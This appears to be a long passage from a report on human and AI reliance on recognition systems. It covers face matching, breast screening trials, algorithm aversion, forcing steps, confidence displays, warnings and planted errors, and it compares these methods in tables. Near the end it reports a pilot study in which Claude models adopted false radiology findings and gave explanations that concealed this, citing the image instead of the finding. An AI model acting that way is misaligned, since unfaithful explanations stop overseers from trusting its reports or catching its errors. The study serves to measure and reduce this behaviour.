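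The check also changes p. Out of 100 alerts, about five false ones and nearly one real one would remain after the review, so a remaining alert is right about one time in six. The school can then apply the rule again to decide whether to check further, for example by asking a staff member who can see the student from a safe distance.

For the face match, the top candidate was the culprit in 45% of searches. Let the harm of arresting an innocent person be 100 and the harm of dropping the real culprit be 50. The table compares two checks. In one, a detective who has seen the score studies the same two pictures again, which catches 20% of errors and overturns 10% of correct matches. In the other, she gets the shop's order records. This catches 90% of errors but overturns 5% of correct matches, perhaps because the culprit used somebody else's phone.

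| Check | Harm prevented | Cost, including new mistakes | Chance the match is right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second look at the pictures | 11 | 2.4 | 48% |
| Order records | 49.5 | 2.1 | 89% |

Both checks satisfy the rule, but that only means each is better than no check, and it may still not be enough. The second look raises the probability only from 45% to 48%, so it adds almost nothing to the case for an arrest. A detective should choose the check with the largest difference between the two sides, then decide whether the remaining doubt is small enough for what she plans to do.

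### Why a second look catches so little

If the innocent man resembles the culprit, a detective who re-examines the match will see the same resemblance that caused the software's error. Howard's experiment also suggests that a "same person" label makes people accept a weaker likeness. Order records have a much higher d because the resemblance has no effect on whose name is on the order.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. It defines *overlap* as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The higher the overlap, the less the AI can add. People often make the problem worse through *correlation neglect*, treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence.

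Suppose the odds that a man is the culprit are one to ten, and the resemblance in the pictures multiplies those odds by ten, making them even. If the detective multiplies by ten for the software's match and again for her own impression of the same resemblance, she counts the resemblance twice and gets odds of ten to one, or a 91% probability that he is the culprit.

In Amin's model, advice from the AI always helps people when overlap is low. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, though a strong AI can still help. With high overlap, it is always better for either the person or the AI to decide alone. Amin assumes that people do not learn to correct for overlap, which may be too pessimistic for trained examiners.

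Evidence from radiology fits the theory quite well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI did not have, or both. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but the contextual information did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI advice.

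### When checking adds errors

The strongest case against general scepticism concerns systems that are better than the people checking them. If a check costs nothing and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the rule becomes:

**d / e > p / (1 − p)**

A system that is right 95% of the time produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so a reviewer has to be at least 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one, or she will add more errors than she removes. For a system that is right 99% of the time, she has to be at least 99 times as likely.

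The face-matching study by Carragher and colleagues shows how hard it is to correct an accurate system's errors without overturning too many of its correct decisions. The 160 participants judged 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with the decisions of a simulated system, which they knew was right 95% of the time. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, still below the system's own. The published averages imply that each person corrected about 1.1 of the system's two errors but overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct decisions. They were about eight times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one, but they needed to be 19 times as likely to match the system's accuracy.

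The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system to help them had a median improvement of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. But they were also misled more often. On the two pairs that the system got wrong, they averaged 1.06 correct answers and the others 1.33, while both groups had averaged about 1.6 on similar pairs without the system. These averages come from only two system errors per person, and Carragher and colleagues could not assign trust at random. Still, it makes sense that trust helps overall when the system is usually right, even though it makes the system's errors harder to catch.

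People's confidence in their face matching had no significant relationship with their accuracy, so it would have been a poor guide to when to overrule the system. Fifteen people got all 40 aided pairs right, and they tended to be good at the task already. Across the study, people who trusted automation more also scored higher with the system's help.

The result changes if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If acting on a wrong output did ten times as much damage as rejecting a correct one, a ratio of 1.9 would be enough, and these reviewers would easily meet it.

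### Who is better at the task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same pattern across many tasks, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations (0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

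The second result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

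Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when the AI is wrong. This is plausible and matches the high scores of Tejeda Lemus's participants, who were identifying everyday objects. It also means that people may be least able to check the system where it is most useful.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found much the same with generative AI. It used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), though the second figure comes from only the 171 results that included the AI working alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but dividing the work may not be the cause,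 since those experiments could differ in other ways.

These averages cover very different tasks and don't determine what to do about any one system. They also measure task performance, whereas the rule depends on harm. But they are good evidence against assuming that a human reviewer must improve the result.

### The Swedish screening trial

A large Swedish trial of breast screening tested using software to help decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third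 reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so AI screening found more cancers without causing more false alarms. Radiologists also had less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The trial's main purpose was to show that the AI procedure was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did.

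The second radiologist's reading was a check, and the software directed it to the women most likely to have cancer. A second reading of every low-risk mammogram would have taken a lot of time and found few cancers.

The trial seems to conflict with the study by Taib and colleagues, in which radiologists missed more cancers when the software had not marked them. Both results can be right, because cancers that the software misses are much rarer in ordinary screening than they were in Taib's experiment. Some women in the Swedish trial may have been worse off because the software gave their mammograms a low score, but more women benefited. The trial can't separate the effects of the risk scores and the marks, and it had no group screened by software alone. It is therefore strong evidence for this way of combining software and radiologists, but not for AI advice in general.

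### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People can also lose the benefit of a good system by rejecting its output. In 1988, the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested why people reject algorithms. In most of their five studies, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw how accurate a statistical model's predictions were, some saw how accurate their own were, and others saw both or neither. All participants then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's predictions or their own.

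The model predicted better than people in every study, but participants who had seen its predictions were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better, and even they tended to choose it less often than people who had not seen its predictions. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered confidence in it every time, while seeing a person's larger mistakes usually had no clear effect on confidence in the person. It is reasonable to think less of a system after an error, but abandoning the model for something worse was a mistake.

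Other experiments have found the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The preference shrank when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

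The two findings are less contradictory than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants usually preferred the model if they had not seen either forecaster at work. So people may start out favouring an algorithm and turn against it once they see it fail, especially when the alternative is their own judgement. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people also responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy rather than underestimating the AI's.

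People's willingness to rely on AI also depends on the task. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a review of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for the decision to be personal; otherwise they preferred a human. MIT Sloan reports that people tended to favour AI for dating a painting, but that patients often want a doctor to diagnose skin cancer even when software is more accurate. Another review, *Not all AI is created equal*, covers 440 results on consumers and finds a small average aversion to AI that depends strongly on context and is changing quickly.

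Recognising an object in a picture seems impersonal and well suited to a machine, so people will probably accept a new recognition system readily until they see it make a mistake. But the mistakes they notice may not be representative. A camera that calls a raccoon a bear may lose its owner's trust, even if it is better than the owner at noticing a person in the dark. When a face search returns the wrong person, its user may still trust it too much because the two faces look alike.

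### Deferring, checking or doing without

Deferring to a system is right when its errors do little harm or when no available check passes the rule. A traveller can reasonably accept an app's name for a flower. Deferring can also be right in serious matters if somebody has tested the system on similar cases and found it much more accurate than the people who would check it, and if accepting a wrong output is not far more harmful than rejecting a correct one.

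Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best arrangement in their experiment was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. The Swedish procedure is similar, though radiologists there still read every mammogram. Letting the AI decide confident cases depends on calibrated scores. At Kenwood High School, the software reportedly gave a 90% score to a bag of crisps it had flagged as a gun, so under a policy of accepting confident outputs, the police would have been sent without any review.

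An output is worth checking when an error could do real harm and someone can find evidence that would reveal it with reasonable effort. The best evidence is usually information the system did not use.

Sometimes, though, it is better not to use the system at all. Suppose the police would not have found a suspect without the face search, so a correct arrest prevents the 50 units of harm from leaving the culprit free. If they check the top candidate only by looking at the pictures again, each search prevents about 20 units of harm through correct arrests but causes about 44, nearly all through wrongful arrests. This check is better than none, but the police would do less harm by not searching. If they use the order records, each search prevents about 21 units and causes about 6.5. A police force that can't or won't obtain independent evidence therefore has a good reason to give up the search,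 even if its software is excellent.

### When nobody knows *p*

People can often decide whether to check an output without knowing p exactly. With the numbers used for the trip home, the doorbell owner should open the picture unless more than about 98% of alerts are right. She may not know whether the true figure is 70% or 90%, but she should open it either way.

When the answer does depend on p, someone has to measure p by checking a random sample of outputs, including those with high scores. If 100 randomly chosen outputs are all right, the error rate is probably below 3%. That may be good enough for sorting parcels but not for deciding whom to arrest. Whoever checks the sample also needs a reliable way to find the right answer, since a second look at the same picture would miss many of the errors.

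An old measurement may no longer apply. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The software detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, with only a slightly higher rate of false alarms. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the data had shifted enough that they needed to recalibrate the threshold. A hospital that had copied the original threshold could have been relying on outdated error rates.

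If p is unknown and a mistake could put someone in jail, it is safest to give the output no weight as proof. Police can use a face match to decide whose records to request, but they should arrest the person only if the other evidence would justify it without the match. That evidence also has to be strong enough to account for how they found the suspect, because a search of millions of faces will often turn up an innocent person who looks like the culprit and lives nearby.

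## Interfaces and procedures that reduce unwarranted reliance

Even when an output is worth checking, the person checking it may do so badly. The design of a screen or procedure can affect both how many wrong outputs people catch and how many correct ones they overturn. A method that only made people reject more outputs would look excellent in a test where every output was wrong, but it would waste much of the benefit of an accurate system. So each method has to be judged by its effect on correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

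### Judging before seeing the output

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can accept an output, most simply by asking for their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but in a quarter of the photographs it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

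When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing step. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% of people who had no AI. But the two groups did about equally well over all the pictures, at 56% and 57%, so the forcing steps must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The published averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may work about as well as answering first.

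People found the interfaces with forcing steps more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that the steps mainly benefit people who enjoy thinking hard. This was true for performance on the whole task, which included choosing the best substitute. But both these people and those who enjoy it less became much better at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, so the difference between the groups may be smaller than the conclusion suggests.

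The effect was smaller among professionals. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of animals for 33 possible findings. Eight gave a provisional diagnosis before they saw the AI's output, and eleven saw it from the start. On the findings with the most reliable answers, when the AI was wrong, those who judged first were right 66% of the time, against 62% for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. With such small groups, these differences could be chance. Judging first did not take more time overall, but the radiologists who did so made little use of the AI. They changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that differed from its output, although it was more accurate than they were.

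People who give their own answer before seeing the AI's can still be misled by bad advice, as the mammography experiment in Milan suggested. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes dermatologists who classified cases alone and then again with AI advice. Their accuracy rose by 3% when the advice was correct and fell by 7% when it was wrong.

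*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant that shows advice only when it contradicts the person's first answer. In one experiment, 86 people judged pairs of faces with an algorithm that was right 92.5% of the time. With this method, people rejected correct advice less often than when they saw the algorithm's verdict from the start. They also kept 84% of the correct first answers that the algorithm contradicted.

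However, when the person and the algorithm made the same mistake, no advice appeared to prompt a second look. Including those cases, people were right about 62% of the time when the algorithm was wrong, compared with 72% when they saw its answer from the start. The method therefore reduced under-reliance but made the algorithm's errors more likely to go uncorrected. Overall accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the algorithm's own but not significantly better than with immediate advice.

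Letting people request advice didn't improve accuracy either. In another of the experiments, 80 people asked for it on about 27% of the pairs, presumably those they found hard. They then followed it more readily than when it appeared automatically.

Forcing steps can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, people asked to consider "what if" questions were less accurate on average than people with no forcing step.

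Judging first is still reasonable for skilled reviewers with enough time. It gives modest protection and also records what they thought before they saw the output. That record may be as useful as the protection, because a hospital or police force can use it to measure how often reviewers abandon a correct answer.

### Showing confidence

People can use confidence scores to choose which outputs to check, provided the scores are calibrated. Suppose a system labels 100 items, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If these figures are accurate, about three labels in the first group and 16 in the second are wrong. A reviewer who checks only the second group and catches 80% of its errors leaves about six errors across both groups.

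Suppose instead that the system makes the same 19 errors, but its confidence has nothing to do with whether it is right. About 11 of the errors will be in the group she doesn't check. She will do the same amount of work and leave about 13 errors, twice as many as before. (These numbers are invented.) She would have done better to check 40 labels at random, because then she could at least have estimated how often the confident ones were wrong.

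Experiments have found little benefit from showing people how confident the AI is. Some participants in the meal experiment also saw a message when the AI was uncertain, but they did no better than people who saw only the explanation. In the face-matching studies, similarity scores did not help people reject wrong verdicts. Kokje and colleagues also tried showing a score only on request. People requested the score when they doubted the algorithm's verdict and then followed the verdict less, which made them less accurate when the algorithm was correct.

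Hedged wording may work better for systems that write descriptions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the phrasing. Hedging helps only if a model hedges more when it is wrong, but the models tested in Copenhagen and Edinburgh apparently did not.

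A yes-or-no flag can cause a different problem, as seen in the veterinary study, where the AI flagged a finding when its confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start identified 20% of the findings that scored just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. A few points of confidence could hardly justify so large a jump, so the flag itself must have influenced them. Among those who made their own judgment before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%. Giving scores near the threshold a label such as "uncertain" might make the jump smaller.

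A range can serve the same purpose when the output is a number. If an AI estimates that 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, the sample seems to pass the 25% cut-off for a DNA test. A range of 20% to 40% would show the pathologist that the true share may be below the cut-off. But the range has to be calibrated too, since one that is too narrow would falsely reassure her.

### Explanations

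An explanation can make a system's wrong output more persuasive, even when it is meant to help people catch errors. If a camera's alert identifies a parcel because there is a brown, rectangular object near the door, the owner may feel that the software has considered the evidence carefully, although a paper shopping bag fits the same description.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. They warn that explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that the large review by Vaccaro and colleagues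 found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

The meal experiment can't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of the AI's suggestions, because everyone who saw a suggestion also saw an explanation. These people did badly when the AI was wrong, which some readers take as evidence that explanations cause over-reliance, but the suggestion alone may have misled them.

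*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants that help explain the mixed results. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the AI's answer less work than doing the task without the AI. If the alert comes with an enlarged picture of the courier's label, the camera's owner can read the name in a second, and if there is no label to enlarge, she has a reason to doubt the alert. A sentence about the object's shape doesn't save her any work, since she still has to open the picture and look.

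By this standard, many explanations of face recognition are unpromising. A heat map highlights the parts of two faces that most influenced the algorithm. It may help an engineer understand why the score was high, but a reviewer who sees that the eyes mattered most still has to decide whether they are the same person's eyes. Kokje and colleagues cite a study by Boyd and colleagues in which an AI's verdict improved people's performance on a task with synthetic faces, but adding a heat map did not. The original pictures, with their dates and resolution, would probably be more useful to a detective than an account of how the software reached its score.

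*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which references to sources had a more balanced effect than explanations did. References made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones, perhaps because a source gives people something to check.

### Warnings and instructions to stay sceptical

Warnings are easy to add, which makes them tempting to rely on. Vicente and Matute tested them in a simulated medical task in which people looked at pictures of tissue and judged whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave advice on 60 samples. Its advice was correct for 50 of them but wrong for every sample with a 60/40 split.

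In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or got no figure. When the AI's advice was wrong, students who had read the error rate misclassified 13% of the samples, compared with 20% for those who had read the accuracy rate and 29% for those who got no figure. The first two groups had the same information, so emphasising errors may have helped, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, some of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes, and the rest got no warning. When the advice was wrong, people with the warning misclassified about 17% of the samples on average, and people without it about 30%. The warnings did no apparent harm when the advice was right.

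The third experiment, with 243 people, tested the general warning again and added a group who worked without AI. The warning's earlier benefit largely disappeared. When the AI's advice was wrong, people got 32% of samples wrong with the warning and 35% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. People who worked without AI got only 4% of the same samples wrong, so the wrong advice caused far more errors than the warning prevented.

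The researchers then switched off the AI and asked everyone to classify more samples alone. People who had not been warned still made more of the kind of error the AI had made than people who had never used it, while people who had been warned did not differ significantly from either group. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* interprets this as a sign that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias. That could be right, but the experiment did not show that the warned group did better than the unwarned one.

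Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a stronger instruction with 131 participants at Paderborn University. Participants either classified abstract shapes or judged whether images were real or AI-generated, first alone and then with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, but its accuracy fell in steps to 45% before recovering. In half of the conditions, participants read an instruction to remain cautious and a reminder that human intuition can help to spot errors. In the other half, they read only that the AI performed well but could make some mistakes.

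The researchers compared people's sensitivity, their ability to tell the two kinds of image apart, with and without the AI. Correct advice raised sensitivity by about 1.5 in the neutral group and 1.4 in the sceptical group, while wrong advice lowered it by 0.68 and 0.64 respectively. So the instruction hardly protected people from bad advice, and it slightly reduced the benefit of good advice. Reported trust had fallen only a little by the end of the period of bad advice.

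This suggests that telling people to be more sceptical adds little if they can't tell which outputs to doubt. It doesn't prove that warnings are useless, because even the neutral group read that the AI could be wrong. Counting cells was easy, so a warned person who looked again could see the right answer, but looking again may not help someone who can't tell a real face from a synthetic one.

Training might work better if it taught people what particular errors look like. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou says that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing such training for teachers, but it has yet to show results. Similar training could show camera owners a dozen false parcel alerts and point out that most happened at dusk.

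### Hiding scores, order and case details

If reviewers give the top candidate in a face search too much attention, the software can shuffle the list. Reviewers will still favour whichever face comes first, but that face will be a random one. Shuffling also discards useful information, because a search that finds the right face usually ranks it first. It would be better for the reviewer to judge the faces in random order, record her conclusion, and only then see the ranks and scores. She would have to explain any later change to her conclusion.

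It is also sensible to keep the person comparing the photographs from seeing biographical details that are irrelevant to whether the faces match, such as the criminal record in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment. A detective may need that record later.

Hiding details would be a mistake for many other tasks. A radiologist who judges a lung nodule should know that the patient smokes, because smoking raises the probability of cancer. The decision to hide a detail should depend on whether it bears on the question the reviewer has to answer and whether someone else will count it again later.

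An institution could also hide whether an opinion came from a person or a machine, but the evidence on whether this helps is inconsistent. In the experiment that Monash Business School describes, more than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a deliberately wrong grade, supposedly from an AI or a fellow teacher. They were less likely to correct a grade that was too harsh if they thought it came from an AI, but the supposed source made little difference to how often they corrected lenient grades.

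*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a contrary result. Four radiologists acted as second readers after either an AI or a human colleague, and the researchers randomly disclosed or hid the source. The odds that the radiologists would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They may have been more suspicious of the AI when they knew the source, but its mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Since people seem to treat the source differently in different tasks, an institution should test the effect of hiding the source before making that a rule.

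### Systems that decline to answer

A classifier can have two thresholds instead of one. It reports a match above the higher threshold and no match below the lower one, and refers anything in between to a person. In the earlier example with 100 labels, a calibrated system that gave no answer in the 40 doubtful cases would give three wrong answers instead of 19. But it would also withhold 24 correct ones, and somebody would have to deal with all 40 cases.

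This arrangement works well when that person has better evidence than the system. A blind person can turn a packet over and take another photograph, and a guard can ask a teacher what a student is holding. The arrangement is less useful if the person has only the same blurred picture. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of retinal photographs, makes a similar point about sending cases to arbitration when an AI and a human reader disagree. Arbitration can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them.

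The Swedish breast screening trial is the best evidence for adjusting human effort to risk, though its software did not decline any cases. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that large screening trials suggest AI can cut radiologists' workload by up to 44% in some settings without finding appreciably fewer cancers.

Referral does not catch confident mistakes like the one at Kenwood. People may also check the remaining outputs less because they assume the system has already removed the difficult cases.

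Designers can apply the same idea to forcing steps, which Buçinca and colleagues suggest using only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would spare people a lot of irritation, but it depends on predicting those cases well, so confident mistakes could again go unnoticed.

### Several models' answers

People who can't check a picture themselves can look for disagreement between models. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that does this for blind users. It has three vision-language models describe a picture three times each. Another model then breaks the nine descriptions into separate claims and summarises where they agree and disagree. For one room, one model described the main piece of furniture as a bed and another as an armchair or couch.

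Fifteen people, nine totally blind and six with some light perception, used the tool with nine pictures the researchers had chosen for being difficult or ambiguous. They received a single description for some pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for others, and the combined versions for the rest. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out unreliable claims.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined versions |
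|---|---|---|---|
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Unreliable claims reported per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Claims rightly reported as wrong or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims reported by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |

The drop in ratings was probably justified, since people had rated single descriptions of difficult pictures at nearly 6 out of 7. The combined versions also led them to doubt more claims that were fine. But when they reported a claim as wrong or speculative, they were mistaken only about one time in eight, compared with about one in five for single descriptions.

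Chen and colleagues say that their approach increased people's ability to identify unreliable claims by a factor of 4.9. This probably overstates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more wrong claims than one, so people had more to find. The study doesn't show what share of the errors they caught. It also used no easy pictures, where disagreement over trivial details might have made people distrust a good description.

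When people saw several descriptions, they reported about 95% of the claims they did because the descriptions were inconsistent. So the tool can't expose a mistake that all three models share, and the summary would list that mistake under agreements. When people saw a single description, they were most often suspicious because it lacked detail, but detail is a poor test of accuracy when a model can invent it.

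The main drawback is time, because someone who uses a screen reader has to listen to the disagreements. That would be tiresome for every picture and dangerous at a road crossing. But 14 of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and their suggested uses included following the path of a tornado. The option seems worth having for important pictures when no sighted person is available.

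### Planted errors and feedback

Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and afterwards tell the screener that the item was fake. This keeps screeners used to finding weapons and measures how often they spot them. An institution could test the people who review its recognition system's outputs in the same way, by occasionally giving them one that it knows to be wrong.

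Suppose a police force plants 50 false matches among a reviewer's real cases over several months, and she rejects 40. Her catch rate is about 80%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. If the force also plants correct matches, it can measure how many she wrongly rejects. It needs both figures to decide whether her review is worth having, but existing records rarely provide them. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends recording every case in which a pathologist overrides the software, but such a log can't reveal errors that both missed.

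Planted errors have to be safe and realistic. A planted gun alert must never reach the police, and planted faces should resemble the culprit as closely as real false matches do, or the reviewer's score will be too high. Too many planted errors could also make people distrust a good system, as frequent errors seem to have done in von Felten's experiment. Support for using planted errors with recognition systems comes more from this reasoning than from direct tests.

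Feedback on ordinary cases can increase people's reliance on an AI. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people learned after each pair of faces whether they had been right, and repeated good experiences with the AI made them rely on it more. This is reasonable if the AI is accurate, but it won't make them better at noticing its rare mistakes. Feedback would probably help more with that if it focused on the system's errors and showed how they could have been recognized. Seeing a system fail at the very start can make people less likely to follow it, as Vicente and Matute note, but it can also make them too reluctant to use it.

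### A second AI as checker

A second AI may help with these human weaknesses because it can check every output without getting bored, but it can also defer to what it is told. Roy and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with four of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about radiology images, then answered again after receiving a false finding. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the model could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

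When the tool was wrong, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave up 83% of its correct answers, while the strongest, Claude Opus 5, gave up only one of 13. But when the same false finding was attributed to a radiologist, Opus 5 gave up 10 of 13. This is a serious problem for a model used as a checker, because a hospital might well give it a human colleague's report.

The two versions also differed in format and in whether the model had to ask for the finding, so the radiologist's authority may not be the whole explanation. Opus 5 resisted the tool, but in 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong. It may have been mostly ignoring the tool, which would be under-reliance when the tool is better than the model.

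Haiku 4.5 abandoned 83% of its correct answers without an instruction to verify the tool's findings against the image, and 50% with one. The instruction reduced the share from 43% to 21% and from 20% to zero for the two middle models, and did not change it for Opus 5. None of these improvements was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The pilot used only 20 cases instead of the planned 251, so the direction of the results deserves more weight than the percentages.

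Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. When the models switched to a wrong answer, their explanations almost never mentioned a disagreement with the finding, and often cited the image as the reason. On one chest image, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as having a normal dome shape. After the false report, it described the dome as lost.

Researchers have begun to test whether remedies for over-reliance that were developed for people also work on AI systems. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tries them on models that look for security flaws in software. In one version, the model commits to an answer before it sees another tool's assurances. When one AI checks another's recognition of a picture, the simplest precaution is to give the second AI the picture without the first one's label. The two may still make the same mistakes, especially if they learned from similar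 data, but the second can't copy the first one's answer. A person or a fixed rule then has to settle any disagreement.

### Comparing the methods

Only the Swedish screening trial's results in the table come from real decisions. The others come from experimental tasks in which nobody depended on the answer, so their effect sizes may not carry over to ordinary work.

| Method | Best evidence | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Where it fits |
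|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first or another forcing step | Buçinca and colleagues; *Who Goes First?* | People followed wrong advice 48% of the time instead of 64%; smaller effect among vets | Probably a slight increase | Skilled reviewers with time for each case |
| Advice only after disagreement | Kokje and colleagues | More of the algorithm's errors survived | Decreased | Accurate systems whose errors people rarely share |
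| Showing confidence | Buçinca and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change | Systems calibrated on local cases |
| Explanations | Five studies cited in *AI Watchdog* | Decreased only when checking became cheaper | Unclear | Outputs that people can trace to visible evidence |
| Warnings | Vicente and Matute; Peters and Scharlau | Decreased in two experiments, hardly at all in two others | None in an easy task, slight increase in a harder one | A cheap addition to other methods |
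| Hiding scores and irrelevant details | Stewart and Kukucka | Removes a known influence; benefit not measured directly | Can discard useful information | Comparing faces or fingerprints |
| Adjusting human effort to risk | The Swedish screening trial | Not measured separately; 80.5% of cancers found instead of 73.8% | Not measured separately | Large numbers of cases with well-tested scores |
| Several models' answers | Chen and colleagues | Reliability ratings fell from 5.78 to 3.93 out of 7 | More correct claims doubted, 13 instead of 5 | Blind users with time to listen |
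| Planted errors and feedback | Fysh and Bindemann, on feedback only | Good experiences increased reliance; planted errors untested here | Could rise if planted errors are too common | Reviewers who rarely see a mistake |
| A second AI | Roy and colleagues | Models often adopted false findings | The strongest model may have ignored its tool | Checkers that don't see the first output |
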